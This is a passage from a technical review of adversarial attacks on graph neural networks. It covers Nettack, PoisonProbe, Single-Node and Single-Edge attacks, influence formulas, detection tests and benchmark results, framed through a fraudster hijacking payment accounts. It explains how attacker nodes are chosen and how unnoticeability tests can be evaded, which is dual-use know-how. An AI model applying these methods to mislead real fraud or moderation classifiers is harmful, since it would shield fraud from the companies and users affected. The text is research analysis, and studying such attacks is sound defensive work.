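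Graph attention networks depart further from the formula because they calculate each neighbour's weight from the features of both nodes. Changing an attacker node's features therefore changes both the message it sends and the weight that message receives at the target. Di Giovanni and colleagues note that attention can help a model ignore irrelevant branches of the graph, but can also weaken useful ones if it identifies the wrong branches.

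A node's influence also depends on how the model combines neighbours. If the model adds their features without dividing by degrees, a node's influence is the number of walks to it. In the chain, that number is 3 for t, 2 for both a and b, and 1 for c, so b loses its advantage over a. If the model takes the maximum of each feature over the neighbours, an attacker node has no effect on a feature until its value exceeds all the others, and then its value alone determines the result.

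### Influence as a random walk

In *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2018) relate influence between nodes in a ReLU GCN to random walks. They measure node y's influence on node x by summing the absolute values of the derivatives of x's final representation with respect to y's features. Dividing this sum by the total for all nodes gives y's share of the influence on x.

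The analysis assumes a GCN that takes a plain average over each node and its neighbours. The chain rule splits each derivative into a sum over walks from x to y. Each walk's term is a product of the same weight matrices, a factor of 1/degree for each step, and a factor for whether the ReLUs along the walk are on. If all walks are equally likely to be on, y's expected share equals the probability that a random walk starting at x, with one step per layer, ends at y. In the four-account chain, a two-step walk from t ends at t with probability 39%, at b with 28%, at a with 22% and at c with 11%.

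The standard GCN uses the symmetric weights $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$ instead of a plain average. Its graph factor is the random-walk probability multiplied by $\sqrt{d_v/d_u}$, so b's influence is 0.340 rather than 0.278. Xu and colleagues consider the difference small, especially when the two nodes have similar degrees. But it can matter when choosing attackers, because the symmetric weights favour accounts with few partners over hubs.

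The assumption about ReLUs is convenient but unrealistic, since whether a unit is on depends on the features. Xu and colleagues still found, when they plotted the influence in trained GCNs, that it was close to the random-walk probabilities. But their result describes an average, and an adversary who knows the model can look for changes that pass through the units that are on. The result is therefore more useful for choosing attacker nodes than for bounding what they can do.

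Random walks also show which targets are exposed to a small group of attackers. In the dense core of a social network, a walk soon spreads almost evenly over a huge number of nodes, so each has a tiny share of the influence. In the sparse, tree-like parts, the walk stays among a few nodes for longer. An adversary with one or two accounts should therefore have more success against a target on the edge of the network than against one in the core, if the two targets have similar margins.

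### Degree and depth

Mafi and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about hubs, but they study an attack with a different goal, which is to maximise a measure of the combined shift in all nodes' scores. In their linear model, the strongest such feature attack changes each node's features by an amount proportional to the square root of its degree, so hubs receive the largest changes. Hubs suit this goal because each one affects many nodes slightly, which does not help an adversary who wants to change one prediction.

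Hubs gain influence over a single target as the number of layers grows, because the end point of a long random walk depends less and less on where it started. In a connected graph, the influence of u on v approaches $\sqrt{d_v d_u}$ divided by the sum of all degrees. In the chain, a overtakes b at six layers, with an influence of 0.282 compared with 0.277. Most GCNs in these experiments have two layers, where the account with fewer partners still has more influence.

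*Indirect Adversarial Attacks via Poisoning Neighbors for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Takahashi, 2020) uses a simpler score to choose an attacker node at a given distance. The score follows the shortest paths to the target and divides by the number of neighbours at each node in between. It accounts for the dilution at a busy shop but ignores the attacker's own degree. Two accounts that reach the target through the same partner therefore get the same score, even though in a two-layer linear GCN an account of degree 2 has twice the influence of one of degree 8.

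### Distance and bottlenecks

Most research on how influence fades with distance aims to help models use information from distant nodes. The loss of that information, called over-squashing, also protects a target from distant attackers.

Di Giovanni and colleagues calculated the graph factor exactly for three artificial graphs, using as many layers as there are steps between the two nodes. For nodes five steps apart, the factor is 0.20 in a ring with extra crossing edges, 0.063 in a plain ring and 0.014 in a path attached to a group of fully connected nodes. They also trained four kinds of GNN to copy a label from one node to the other. The models failed at shorter distances on the path graph, which has the smallest factor, than on the other two, and performed best on the ring with crossing edges, which has the largest.

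They also prove that the influence falls exponentially with distance when few walks join the two nodes and every node's degree exceeds 2wp (for the ReLU), where w is the largest weight and p is the number of units per layer. With 16 units per layer and a largest weight of 0.5, every node would need more than 16 edges. The average paper in Cora-ML has fewer than six, so the guarantee would not apply. Di Giovanni and colleagues argue that larger weights raise sensitivity everywhere, so nearby nodes still have far more influence on average.

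Distance alone is a poor measure of influence when two nodes are connected by several routes. *Understanding Oversquashing in GNNs through the Lens of Effective Resistance* (2023) treats each edge of the graph as a resistor in an electrical circuit and uses the resistance between two nodes to bound the influence between them. In the chain, the resistance between c and t is 2. The direct payment from c to t lowers it to 2/3, because current can now take either route.

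Resistance misses some bottlenecks, though. *Short-Range Oversquashing* (2025) gives an example in which the resistance between two nodes stays at 2 while information loss worsens as the graph grows. Similarly, two customers in the payment network who are connected only through the shop always have a resistance of 2 between them, but their influence on each other in a two-layer GCN is inversely proportional to the shop's degree.

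*Over-Squashing in GNNs and Causal Inference of Rewiring Strategies* (2025) instead measures each node's share of the target's total sensitivity, estimated from the graph and the number of layers. This share makes pairs of nodes easier to compare, but it does not show whether an attack would succeed. An attacker with a 10% share may change the prediction for a target with a small margin but fail against one with a large margin.

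### When neighbours tend to have unlike labels

The influence formula gives the size of a node's effect, but its direction depends on what the model has learned. *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2021) analyses the direction for edge changes in a two-layer linear model, assuming that all nodes have similar neighbourhoods and that features indicate the class. If neighbours tend to share a label, an edge change harms the prediction only if it adds a link to a node of another class or removes one to a node of the same class. Changing an edge at the target, which the written rule from 2018 allows in an influencer attack, also does more damage than changing one further away.

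If neighbours tend to have different labels, the harmful link can instead be one to a node with the target's own label. Suppose every fraudulent account trades with four honest ones and every honest account with four fraudulent ones, and the features reveal the class perfectly. In a two-layer model with plain averaging, 68% of the information that reaches a fraudulent target comes from fraudulent accounts, including the target itself. Linking the target to an honest account raises this to 70% and makes the correct prediction safer. Linking it to another fraudulent account lowers it to 64%, because that account's representation after one layer consists mostly of its honest partners' features.

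The reversal requires the target and the attacker node to have enough edges. If the attacker node has no other partners, its representation consists only of its own features and the target's, so a link to an honest account misleads the prediction, as in a homophilous graph. Zhu and colleagues give the exact conditions for the reversal, which with two classes and four partners per account happens when fewer than 25% of an account's partners share its label. An adversary trying to shield a fraudulent account therefore needs to know how fraudsters trade in that network, as well as which accounts are close to the target.

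## Nettack: searching for changes the attackers can make

An adversary who controls a few accounts must choose which of their features and edges to change. Nettack, the algorithm that Zügner and colleagues published with their attack model, makes these choices one at a time, using a simplified version of the GCN. Researchers still compare new attacks with it, and many have copied its test conditions.

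### Why an exact search is out of reach

There are far too many possible attacks to try them all. With five attacker nodes in Cora-ML, the adversary can alter 14,035 pairs of papers, and there are about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose five of those pairs. Testing each choice means retraining the model, so at one training run per second, the search would take more than 100 billion years, even without considering changes to features.

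Adversaries who alter images can find the most harmful tiny changes by calculating the derivative of the model's error with respect to each pixel. But an edge cannot change by a tiny amount, because it is either present or absent. Zügner and colleagues compared the derivatives for edges with the actual effects of adding or removing the edges. The derivatives often failed to match the effects, and sometimes even wrongly indicated whether a change would help or hinder the attack.

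### One change at a time

Nettack avoids the retraining by planning the attack on a surrogate model, which is a two-layer GCN without the ReLU. The adversary trains the surrogate once on the clean graph and then keeps its combined weight matrix W fixed. The goal is to make the surrogate loss as large as possible, where S contains the surrogate's scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max_{c \neq c_{old}} S_{v_0,c} - S_{v_0,c_{old}}, \qquad S = \hat{A}^2 X W.$$

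This is the attack model's objective with the surrogate in place of the retrained GCN, so a positive loss again means that another class scores higher than the original one.

Nettack lists every edge and feature change that the rules permit and calculates the loss after each one. It makes the change that gives the highest loss, then repeats this on the altered graph until the budget runs out. The developer then trains the real model, including the ReLU, on the final graph. The attack succeeds only if changes chosen to mislead the surrogate also mislead this model.

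Each candidate is quick to score because the influence formula directly gives the effect of a feature change, and Nettack can update the influences after an edge change without recalculating them all.

Always taking the best single change can miss the best combination. In the four-account chain c–a–t–b, suppose the adversary controls c and can make two changes. The features of t, a and b again favour the correct class by 0.46 each, those of c favour the wrong class by 1, and the target's margin is 0.30. Linking c to b lowers the margin to 0.136, compared with 0.142 for linking c to t and 0.165 for flipping a feature at c. Nettack would therefore link c to b and then flip a feature at c, for a final margin of −0.087. Linking c to t before flipping the feature would give −0.123. Both pairs of changes mislead the model here, but if the margin were 0.1 higher in every case, only the second pair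 would.

*Scalable Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2020), which introduces a competing attack, makes the same criticism that Nettack considers one edge at a time and so misses interactions between changes. The competing attack adjusts all edges and features together, and it lowered accuracy further in tests of attacks on whole graphs.

### How the attacker set limits the search

The attacker set determines how many edges Nettack has to check. In Cora-ML, a direct attack has 2,809 candidate edges, about a fifth as many as an influencer attack with five attackers. GreatX excludes any deletion that would leave a node with no edges.

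The running time grows in proportion to

$$\Delta \cdot |\mathcal{A}| \cdot (N \cdot t + D),$$

where Δ is the budget, |𝒜| is the number of attacker nodes, N is the number of nodes in the graph, t is the number of nodes within two steps of the target, and D is the number of features. For each of the Δ changes, Nettack checks up to N edges and D features at every attacker node. Checking an edge means updating the target's two-step neighbourhood, while checking a feature takes a fixed amount of time. An influencer attack with five attackers should therefore take about five times as long as a direct attack with the same budget.

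*Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) reports roughly similar results. Its experiments used all of a target's neighbours as attackers, about four nodes on average, and changed only edges. On Cora, Nettack took 1.2 seconds per target for a direct attack and 4.0 for an influencer attack. On PubMed, which has about eight times as many papers, it took 40 and 121 seconds. It could not handle the much larger Reddit graph.

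The same work introduced a faster method, SGA, which searches only the target's surroundings and a few promising nodes from the class the surrogate ranks second for the target. An influencer attack with SGA took 0.012 seconds on Cora and 15 seconds on Reddit. On the three citation graphs, SGA's influencer attacks did about as much damage as Nettack's, so most of the edges Nettack checks seem to be of little use to the adversary.

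### Two tests for unnoticeable changes

People can compare an altered image with the original by eye, but they can't do this for a graph with thousands of nodes. Zügner and colleagues also argue that a budget alone is not enough to keep an attack unnoticeable, especially when the adversary needs many changes. Nettack therefore rejects any change that fails either of two tests.

The first test checks the degree distribution. In many real networks, most nodes have few edges and a few have very many. A power law describes this pattern by making the probability of degree x proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$, so a larger α means fewer hubs. Nettack estimates α from the n nodes whose degree is at least some minimum $d_{min}$:

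$$\alpha \approx 1 + n \left[\sum_{i} \ln \frac{d_i}{d_{min} - \tfrac{1}{2}}\right]^{-1}.$$

It fits one α to the original graph, one to the altered graph and one to the degrees of both graphs together. If l is the log-likelihood of a set of degrees under its fitted law, the test statistic is

$$\Lambda = 2\left[\,l(\text{original}) + l(\text{altered}) - l(\text{combined})\,\right].$$

Λ is zero when the graphs are identical, and it grows as two separate laws fit the degrees better than one shared law. Statisticians usually conclude that two samples differ when Λ exceeds 3.84. Two samples from the same law exceed that value 5% of the time. Nettack requires Λ to stay below about 0.004, which two samples from the same law would exceed 95% of the time. Zügner and colleagues chose this strict limit because someone looking for manipulation would rather investigate too often than miss an attack.

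The limit is less strict than it sounds, because the 95% figure applies to two independent samples. The altered graph is a copy of the original with a few edges changed, so Λ starts at zero.

The second test checks which words appear together. An abstract might look odd if it contained two words that no earlier abstract had combined. Deleting a word cannot create a new combination, so Nettack always allows it. It allows the adversary to add word i to paper u only if

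$$\frac{1}{|B_u|} \sum_{j \in B_u} \frac{E_{ij}}{d_j} > \sigma,$$

where $B_u$ is the set of words originally in the paper, $E_{ij}$ is 1 if words i and j have appeared together in any paper and 0 otherwise, and $d_j$ is the number of words that have appeared with j. The left side is the probability of arriving at i by picking a random word from the paper and then a random word that has appeared with it. The threshold σ is half the value for a word that has appeared with every word in the paper.

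Suppose a paper contains "Bayesian", "inference" and "method", which have appeared with 10, 20 and 1,000 other words. Their terms in the sum are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.001, so a new word must score more than 0.0755, half of the total. A word that has appeared only with "Bayesian" passes. A word that has appeared with "inference" and "method" but not "Bayesian" fails, because those two have appeared with so many other words that their terms add up to only 0.051.

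The tests affected which words Nettack changed. Without the tests, the words it changed most often in papers on neural networks included "david", which had never occurred in that class, and "efforts", which had occurred twice. With the tests, they included "probabilistic", "probability" and "bayesian", which had each occurred at least 25 times. The attack on the surrogate still succeeded under both tests.

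### What an observer would notice

The degree test counts each node's edges but ignores where they lead. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, point out that an adversary could repeatedly swap the endpoints of two edges and so rewire a graph completely while preserving its degree distribution. If account a pays b and c pays d, the adversary can make a pay d and c pay b without changing any account's number of partners.

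Adversaries can also choose their changes to pass such tests. Jo, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, examined the degree test and three similar measures. For each measure, they generated four times as many harmful edges in Cora as they needed and kept those that disturbed the measure least. This reduced the measures' scores by 64% to 100%, while the attack lost at most two percentage points of its effect on accuracy. Against the degree test, the attack became slightly stronger. None of the measures detected the attack at the usual 5% significance level until the harmful edges exceeded 10% of the graph's original edge count, or more than 500 edges in Cora.

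Those attacks aimed to lower accuracy across the whole graph, and Nettack's limit on Λ is far below the usual one, so their figures do not apply directly to Nettack. But a test on the whole graph is poorly suited to detecting an attack on one node, because an adversary can replace a typical paper's whole neighbourhood while hardly changing the degree distribution of the 2,810 nodes.

An observer can detect attacks better by examining individual links. Jo and colleagues ranked Cora's edges by how similar the words of the two linked papers were. A randomly chosen attack edge ranked as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine edge about 81% of the time, and 87% of the time when they used a model trained to score edges. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* proposes that an adversary who adds nodes to a graph should consider how likely their links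 would be to appear naturally. Unlike the degree test, this requirement is hard to enforce as a fixed limit after each change, so the paper adds it to the adversary's objective.

An influencer attack may be harder to notice than a direct one, because the changes are less concentrated. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* measures how much each attack alters nodes' tendency to link to others of similar degree. On CiteSeer, Nettack's direct attacks changed this tendency by 3.2% on average, and its influencer attacks by 1.6%.

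Even an unnoticed change might alter the correct answer. Gosch and colleagues tested this on synthetic graphs with two classes, where they knew how the data was generated and could calculate the best possible prediction. They matched the numbers of edges within and between classes to Cora. In one version, features alone allowed 68% accuracy, and features and edges together allowed 92%. They then linked each target to nodes of the other class, adding as many edges as the 2018 budget allowed, which was the target's degree plus two. This changed the best possible prediction for 99.4% of targets. Adding only three edges changed it for 47%.

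A model that changes its prediction in such a case is responding correctly to the evidence it has. The adversary still benefits, because a fraudulent account remains fraudulent after it is linked to honest ones. A better classifier trained on the same data would make the same mistake, so the company would have to detect the false links or use other evidence.

### The 2018 results

Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on Cora-ML, CiteSeer and PolBlogs, a network of 1,222 political blogs with 16,714 links. They labelled 20% of the nodes, using half of these for training and half to decide when to stop. From the unlabelled nodes that the surrogate classified correctly, they chose 40 targets: the 10 with the highest margins, the 10 with the lowest and 20 at random. They repeated this for five random splits of each graph.

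The budget for each target was its degree plus two. Influencer attacks used five random nodes from the target's neighbourhood. The researchers retrained the model after every attack. Besides the GCN, they tested Column Network, which also combines information from neighbours, and DeepWalk, which learns a representation of each node from random walks and ignores features. The table shows the share of targets that each model still classified correctly.

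| Graph | Model | Clean graph | Direct attack | Random edges at the target | Influencer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | GCN | 90% | 1% | 61% | 67% |
| Cora-ML | Column Network | 84% | 17% | 52% | 68% |
| Cora-ML | DeepWalk | 82% | 2% | 46% | 59% |
| CiteSeer | GCN | 88% | 2% | 60% | 62% |
| CiteSeer | Column Network | 76% | 20% | 52% | 54% |
| CiteSeer | DeepWalk | 71% | 1% | 38% | 48% |
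| PolBlogs | GCN | 93% | 6% | 36% | 86% |
| PolBlogs | Column Network | 92% | 47% | 56% | 62% |
| PolBlogs | DeepWalk | 63% | 6% | 30% | 91% |

The direct attack misled the GCN about almost every target. A budget of the target's degree plus two is generous, though, since it lets the adversary cut nearly all of the target's edges or give it more new neighbours than old ones. The influencer attack was much weaker, but it lowered the GCN's accuracy by 23 percentage points on Cora-ML and 26 on CiteSeer without altering the target's own features.

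On PolBlogs, the influencer attack lowered the GCN's score by only 7 points. The average blog there has 27 neighbours, compared with fewer than six for the average paper in Cora-ML, so five attackers probably supply a much smaller part of the model's information about the target. In CiteSeer the average is below four, so many targets cannot have had five direct neighbours. Zügner and colleagues do not explain how they chose the remaining attackers.

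### Random edges at the target

The column for random edges comes from a simple baseline. At each step, the researchers linked the target to a random node from a different class, without using the surrogate. This did more damage than the optimised influencer attack for all nine combinations of graph and model. For the GCN, the difference was only 2 points on CiteSeer, or about four of the 200 targets, but 50 points on PolBlogs.

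The likely reason is that the influencers were already the target's neighbours, so the adversary could delete their edges to the target but could add edges only to other nodes. The baseline gave the target several new neighbours from a different class. An adversary who can send money to the target from a few accounts in a different class may therefore do more harm than one who has hijacked five of its partners and optimised every change. The first adversary must, however, know which accounts belong to a different class.

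The result depends partly on how many neighbours the adversary controls. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* repeated the comparison with 1,000 random targets per graph, a budget equal to the target's degree, and all of the target's neighbours as attackers. The semi-random baseline, DICE, removed an edge to a node of the same class or added one to a node of a different class. The figures are again the share of targets that a retrained GCN classified correctly.

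| Graph | Clean graph | Nettack at the target | DICE at the target | Nettack at the neighbours | DICE at the neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.5% | 2.4% | 60.2% | 56.4% | 82.4% |
| CiteSeer | 71.6% | 6.0% | 57.8% | 39.2% | 71.1% |
| PubMed | 86.5% | 3.4% | 67.1% | 72.0% | 85.9% |

On Cora and CiteSeer, though not on PubMed, the optimised influencer attack did more damage when it controlled all of the target's neighbours than DICE did when applied to the target itself. DICE had almost no effect when applied to the neighbours, so an adversary who can't change the target's own edges depends heavily on choosing the right changes.

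GreatX also strengthens the influencer attack by choosing the neighbours that most support the correct class, rather than choosing at random. To find them, it calculates for each neighbour how much the target's margin would fall if that neighbour's edge were removed. Its influencer results are therefore not directly comparable with those from the 2018 experiment.

### Where the attack failed to transfer

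The influencer attack on PolBlogs raised DeepWalk's accuracy from 63% to 91%, which contradicts Zügner and colleagues' conclusion that attacks planned on the surrogate transfer to all three models on every graph. They do not explain the result. Nettack selected these changes because they would mislead a linear GCN, and it could not test their effect on DeepWalk. Direct attacks on PolBlogs lowered DeepWalk's accuracy to 6%, so the failure was specific to influencer attacks.

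An adversary rarely knows which model a company uses. Not knowing made little difference to direct attacks on the GCN and DeepWalk, though Column Network still classified 47% of its PolBlogs targets correctly. In an influencer attack meant to get an innocent account flagged, using the wrong surrogate can make the company's model more likely to classify the account as innocent.

### The choice of targets

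Later studies copied the method of choosing 40 targets by margin. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* that this method can leave out nodes with many edges, which are harder to attack, and so make attacks look more successful than they are. In the 2018 results, a high degree offered little protection. After a direct attack, the GCN correctly classified 0.3% of targets with up to five edges and 5% of those with more than 100. But the budget grew with the target's degree, so the adversary could make more than 100 changes at the largest hubs.

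Ngo and colleagues instead allowed one change per target and chose 50 targets, including the 10 with the highest degree and the 10 with the lowest. Nettack made a retrained GCN misclassify 33% of the targets on Cora and 36% on CiteSeer. These were the highest rates among the seven attacks tested, though the lead over the next best was smaller than the variation between runs. When the GCN's weights stayed fixed, the newer attack PR-BCD did better, with 32% against Nettack's 30% on Cora and 35% against 28% on CiteSeer. Nettack is therefore still competitive eight years later, but a single change fails against most targets.

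### Attacks with partial knowledge

Zügner and colleagues also tested an adversary who sees only part of the graph. They started with the target's direct neighbours, then added nodes two steps away, and continued outwards until they had a chosen fraction of the Cora graph. They trained Nettack's surrogate and selected its changes using only this part, then made the same changes in the full graph and trained a GCN on it.

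A direct attack still did considerable damage when the adversary saw only 10% of the graph, or about 280 papers. An influencer attack needed about 75%, or about 2,100 papers, as well as more changes. The 10% consisted of the papers closest to the target, which are the most useful to know. A fraudster who has hijacked five accounts can see those accounts' own payments but might know little about the target's other partners, so the fraudster probably knows much less than the 2018 influencer attack required.

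## Attacks from a single node

Nettack's influencer attack in 2018 used five of the target's neighbours and still did much less damage than a direct attack. An adversary might control only one account, and that account might not be a neighbour of the target. Later experiments measured how much damage a single attacker node can do, and how much weaker an attack becomes when the adversary does not modify the target itself.

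### PoisonProbe: the smallest change that works

Takahashi designed PoisonProbe to find the smallest change to one node's features that makes a GCN give another node a chosen wrong label. All edges stay as they are. The model's weights also stay fixed, so this is an evasion attack despite its name. If the attacker node u has features $x_u$ and the adversary wants the target v to receive the label $c^*$, PoisonProbe looks for new features $x'_u$ that minimise

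$$\|x'_u - x_u\|_2 + \lambda \cdot \max\left(0,\ \max_{c \neq c^*} S_{v,c} - S_{v,c^*}\right).$$

The first term is the size of the change. The second is how far the target's score for the wanted label falls below its highest score for any other label, and is zero once the wanted label leads. PoisonProbe reduces the sum in up to 1,000 small steps, adjusting all of the attacker's features together. It then repeats the search, lowering λ after a success to give more weight to keeping the change small, and raising λ after a failure. After nine rounds, it returns the smallest change that worked.

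For each distance, Takahashi drew 200 random combinations of target, wanted label and attacker node. The table shows how often the attack succeeded. Takahashi calls the first graph Cora-ML, but it has 2,708 papers, the same number as Cora.

| Steps from attacker to target | Layers in the GCN | Cora | CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 92% | 100% |
| 3 | 2 | 0% | 8% |
| 3 | 3 | 54% | 87% |
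| 4 | 4 | 17% | 64% |

In a two-layer GCN, changing a node's features cannot affect the prediction for a node three steps away, so the attack cannot have caused the 8% success rate at that distance on CiteSeer. The model may already have given those targets the label that Takahashi drew for them. Nettack, limited to one neighbour, succeeded in 68% of cases on Cora and 55% on CiteSeer.

These attacker nodes were chosen at random. An adversary who can choose the node would use Takahashi's score, which favours nodes whose path to the target runs through nodes with few neighbours. Among the nodes two steps from the target on Cora, attacks from the highest-scoring node succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 89.5% for the lowest-scoring node. The choice had more effect on the size of the change, which averaged 4.8 for the highest-scoring node and 44.7 for the lowest. In 85% of cases, the highest-scoring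 node needed the smallest change of all the candidates.

PoisonProbe reached a 99% success rate with no limit on the size of the change. Takahashi defines the size as a Euclidean distance, which cannot exceed √1,433 ≈ 37.9 for 1,433 features between 0 and 1. The published average is higher, at 44.7, so the published sizes are probably squared distances. Inserting or deleting one word would then count as 1, and the average change for the best node would be equivalent to about five words. With a maximum size of 1, the success rate from two steps away was about 65% for the best node and 40% for a random one. However, PoisonProbe can also set a feature to a fraction such as 0.3, which no edit to a paper can produce because a word is either present or absent.

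The attacks also had side effects, because the attacker node influences nodes besides the target. On Cora, the median attack from a neighbour caused errors at 4 other nodes, and the median attack from two steps away caused errors at 13 or 14. Takahashi added a penalty for such errors, but for attacks from two steps away it only lowered the average number of errors from 22.2 to 22.1. A fraudster who wants to change one prediction might therefore change a dozen others, which could alert the company.

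### Single-Node: a limit on changed words

Finkelshtein, Baskin and colleagues (2020), in *Single-Node Attacks for Fooling Graph Neural Networks*, limited how much the adversary could change. Their example is a Twitter user who writes a post that makes a model misjudge somebody else's account. The adversary needs access to the model's gradients, or to those of an imitation trained on the model's answers. The weights stay fixed, and the attack updates a vector of changes η at the attacker node:

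$$\eta \leftarrow \eta + \gamma\, \nabla_\eta\, J\big(f_\theta(A, X^{\eta})_v,\ \hat{y}_v\big).$$

Here $X^{\eta}$ is the feature matrix with η added to the attacker's row, and $\hat{y}_v$ is the model's original prediction for the target. J measures how far the new prediction is from the original one, and γ is the step size. Each update moves the attacker's features in the direction that weakens the original prediction fastest. When features only record whether a word is present, the attack instead flips the feature with the largest gradient, recalculates the gradients and repeats until the prediction changes or it reaches the limit.

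The researchers wanted to change fewer words than an average item contains, so that the result would not look odd. On Cora, the limit is 14 words, and an average paper contains about 19 of the words on the list. The limit exceeds the average on the other two datasets. It is 37 words on CiteSeer, where the average paper has 33, and 1,000 words on Twitter, where the average user has used about 520. On Twitter, the attacker can change each word's frequency by up to 0.01, about 11 times the average frequency of a word that a user has used. The attack usually needed fewer words than the limit allowed, but the Twitter results still come from a much looser limit than the researchers intended.

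The experiments compared three ways of choosing the attacker node. One picks a random node from the target's receptive field. Another picks the node whose features have the largest gradient. A third picks the target's neighbour that has the fewest neighbours of its own, which requires no access to the model. The table shows the accuracy of a two-layer GCN on the test nodes.

| Attacker node | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Twitter |
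|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean graph) | 80.5% | 68.5% | 78.5% | 89.1% |
| Random | 71.5% | 47.7% | 74.3% | 85.5% |
| Random, excluding neighbours | 76.5% | 61.2% | 75.5% | 87.8% |
| Two random nodes | 67.8% | 42.2% | 69.9% | 84.8% |
| Largest gradient | 64.4% | 37.5% | 68.5% | 53.9% |
| Neighbour with fewest neighbours | 61.2% | 34.5% | 66.0% | 55.8% |
| The target itself (direct attack) | 53.4% | 23.4% | 46.3% | 80.1% |

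A randomly chosen attacker node lowered accuracy by 9 points on Cora and 21 on CiteSeer, but by only about 4 on PubMed and Twitter. According to the paper's introduction, choosing the attacker deliberately lowers accuracy by 35 points on average, but in the table the drop is about 23 points when the attacker is the node with the largest gradient and 25 when it is the node with the fewest neighbours.

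The attack's effect comes more from the new feature values than from the loss of the neighbour's original information. Setting all of a random attacker's features to zero on PubMed lowered accuracy by less than one point. The results varied little between types of model. On Cora, a random attacker node lowered the accuracy of a graph attention network by 10 points and that of GraphSAGE, another common GNN, by 8.

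### Choosing the attacker node

Choosing the target's neighbour with the fewest edges as the attacker roughly doubled the damage on Cora, from 9 points to 19. On PubMed, one attacker chosen this way did about as much damage as three random ones, which lowered accuracy to 66.9%. This fits the influence formula, in which a neighbour with few edges influences the target more than a hub does. An adversary who can see the target's neighbours and count their edges can therefore choose an effective attacker without knowing anything about the model.

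On the three citation graphs, this simple rule even worked better than the gradient. Finkelshtein and colleagues suggest that a single gradient step cannot distinguish well between several harmful attackers. The gradient shows the effect of a very small change, while the attack makes many changes one after another.

On Twitter, attacking through a chosen neighbour lowered accuracy by 33 points, compared with 9 for a direct attack. The influence formula may explain the difference. The average account in this graph has about 46 links. Suppose a target has 45 neighbours, 44 with 45 neighbours each and one linked only to the target. In a two-layer linear GCN, the target's influence on itself is 0.032, while that of the neighbour with one link is 0.054. The target's own features make up only a small part of its well-connected neighbourhood, but the features of the neighbour with one link are barely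 diluted before they reach the target. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the test set had only 249 users and the results for chosen attackers varied by about 10 points between runs.

The distance results agree with PoisonProbe's. Finkelshtein and colleagues also trained eight-layer models, so that attackers up to eight steps away could in principle affect the target. The damage shrank with distance and levelled off at about four steps. They suggest that the extra layers learn to pass on little of their input, since most of these graphs need only two layers.

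*GAIM* (2024) also ranks nodes by the changes they could cause at their neighbours, which it estimates with a linear surrogate. But it looks for nodes that can mislead the model about many neighbours, because it is designed mainly to lower overall accuracy. A node that ranks highly may therefore have little influence on the one account a fraudster cares about. The paper calls the nodes it modifies "target nodes", although they are attackers in the 2018 terminology.

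### When the adversary needs a particular label

The accuracy figures count any wrong label as a success. Finkelshtein and colleagues also tested attacks that had to produce a specific label. With a random attacker node, these succeeded for 9.1% of test papers on Cora, 21.6% on CiteSeer and 12.7% on PubMed. When the attacker was the test paper's neighbour with the fewest connections, the rates were 17.0%, 30.9% and 17.2%. When any wrong label counted, attacks from that neighbour succeeded for at least 24% of the Cora papers and at least 50% of the CiteSeer papers that the model had originally classified correctly.

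Some of these successes may not come from the attack. The clean model already misclassifies 21.5% of PubMed's test papers. There are only two possible wrong labels, so about half of those papers would have the required label by chance. If the count includes them, they explain most of the 12.7%. In the paper's tests on the GCN, the feature attack failed for more than two thirds of nodes, yet the paper concludes that a single attacker can force a GNN to give any other node a label of the attacker's choice.

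These low rates are hard to reconcile with PoisonProbe's results, which also came from random attackers aiming for a specific label. PoisonProbe succeeded more than 90% of the time when the attacker was a neighbour of the target, with a change of size less than 1, or less than one word. Scaling may explain the difference. Kipf and Welling divided each paper's features by their sum, so each word in a 19-word paper has a value of about 0.05. Takahashi used Kipf's GCN code. If Takahashi kept this scaling, PoisonProbe could raise a word's value from 0 to 1 and give it the weight of 19 ordinary words. The 99% success rate would then show that a GCN is sensitive to a node two steps away, but not that a realistic edit to that node would mislead it.

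### One edge instead of several words

Finkelshtein and colleagues' other attack, Single-Edge, adds or removes one edge at a random attacker node. On a two-layer GCN, the other end can be the target or one of its neighbours, and the attack chooses the edge with the most harmful gradient. This lowered accuracy to 70.5% on Cora, 48.2% on CiteSeer and 59.7% on PubMed. Changing one edge was about as harmful as the best change to 14 words at a random node on Cora, or 37 words on CiteSeer. On PubMed, it was much more harmful than the word changes, which had left accuracy at 74.3%.

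When the attack could choose any edge in the graph, not just those at a given attacker node, accuracy fell to 29.7% on Cora, 11.9% on CiteSeer and 15.3% on PubMed. The chosen edge may well be one at the target. On Twitter, accuracy fell only from 89.1% to 82.0%, probably because one edge matters little to an account with dozens of others.

Adding more edges at the same random node hardly strengthened the attack. On PubMed, it lowered accuracy from 65.1% to 64.5%. The paper does not explain why accuracy under Single-Edge is 65.1% in this comparison and 59.7% in the main results.

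### How much a direct attack gains

To measure how much less effective an attack is when it leaves the target unedited, an experimenter has to allow the same kind and number of changes as in an attack that edits the target. Mafi and colleagues did this with SepAttack, which changes only features. It uses the influence formula to score each word change, multiplying the attacker node's influence on the target by the word's effect on the gap between the correct class and the second-ranked class. It then makes the permitted changes with the highest scores. In direct mode it edits the target, and in influence mode it can edit all of the target's neighbours. The researchers attacked 40 correctly classified papers per graph and averaged the results over five runs.

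With five word changes on Cora, SepAttack misled the model on 23.0% of targets when attacking them directly and 19.0% when attacking through their neighbours. Nettack, limited to changing words, succeeded in 19.5% and 16.5% of cases. With a single change, SepAttack's rates were 13.0% and 9.5%. Its 4-point gap at five changes is about 8 of 200 attacks, so the gap's exact size is uncertain. But direct attacks did better for both methods, on both graphs and at almost every budget.

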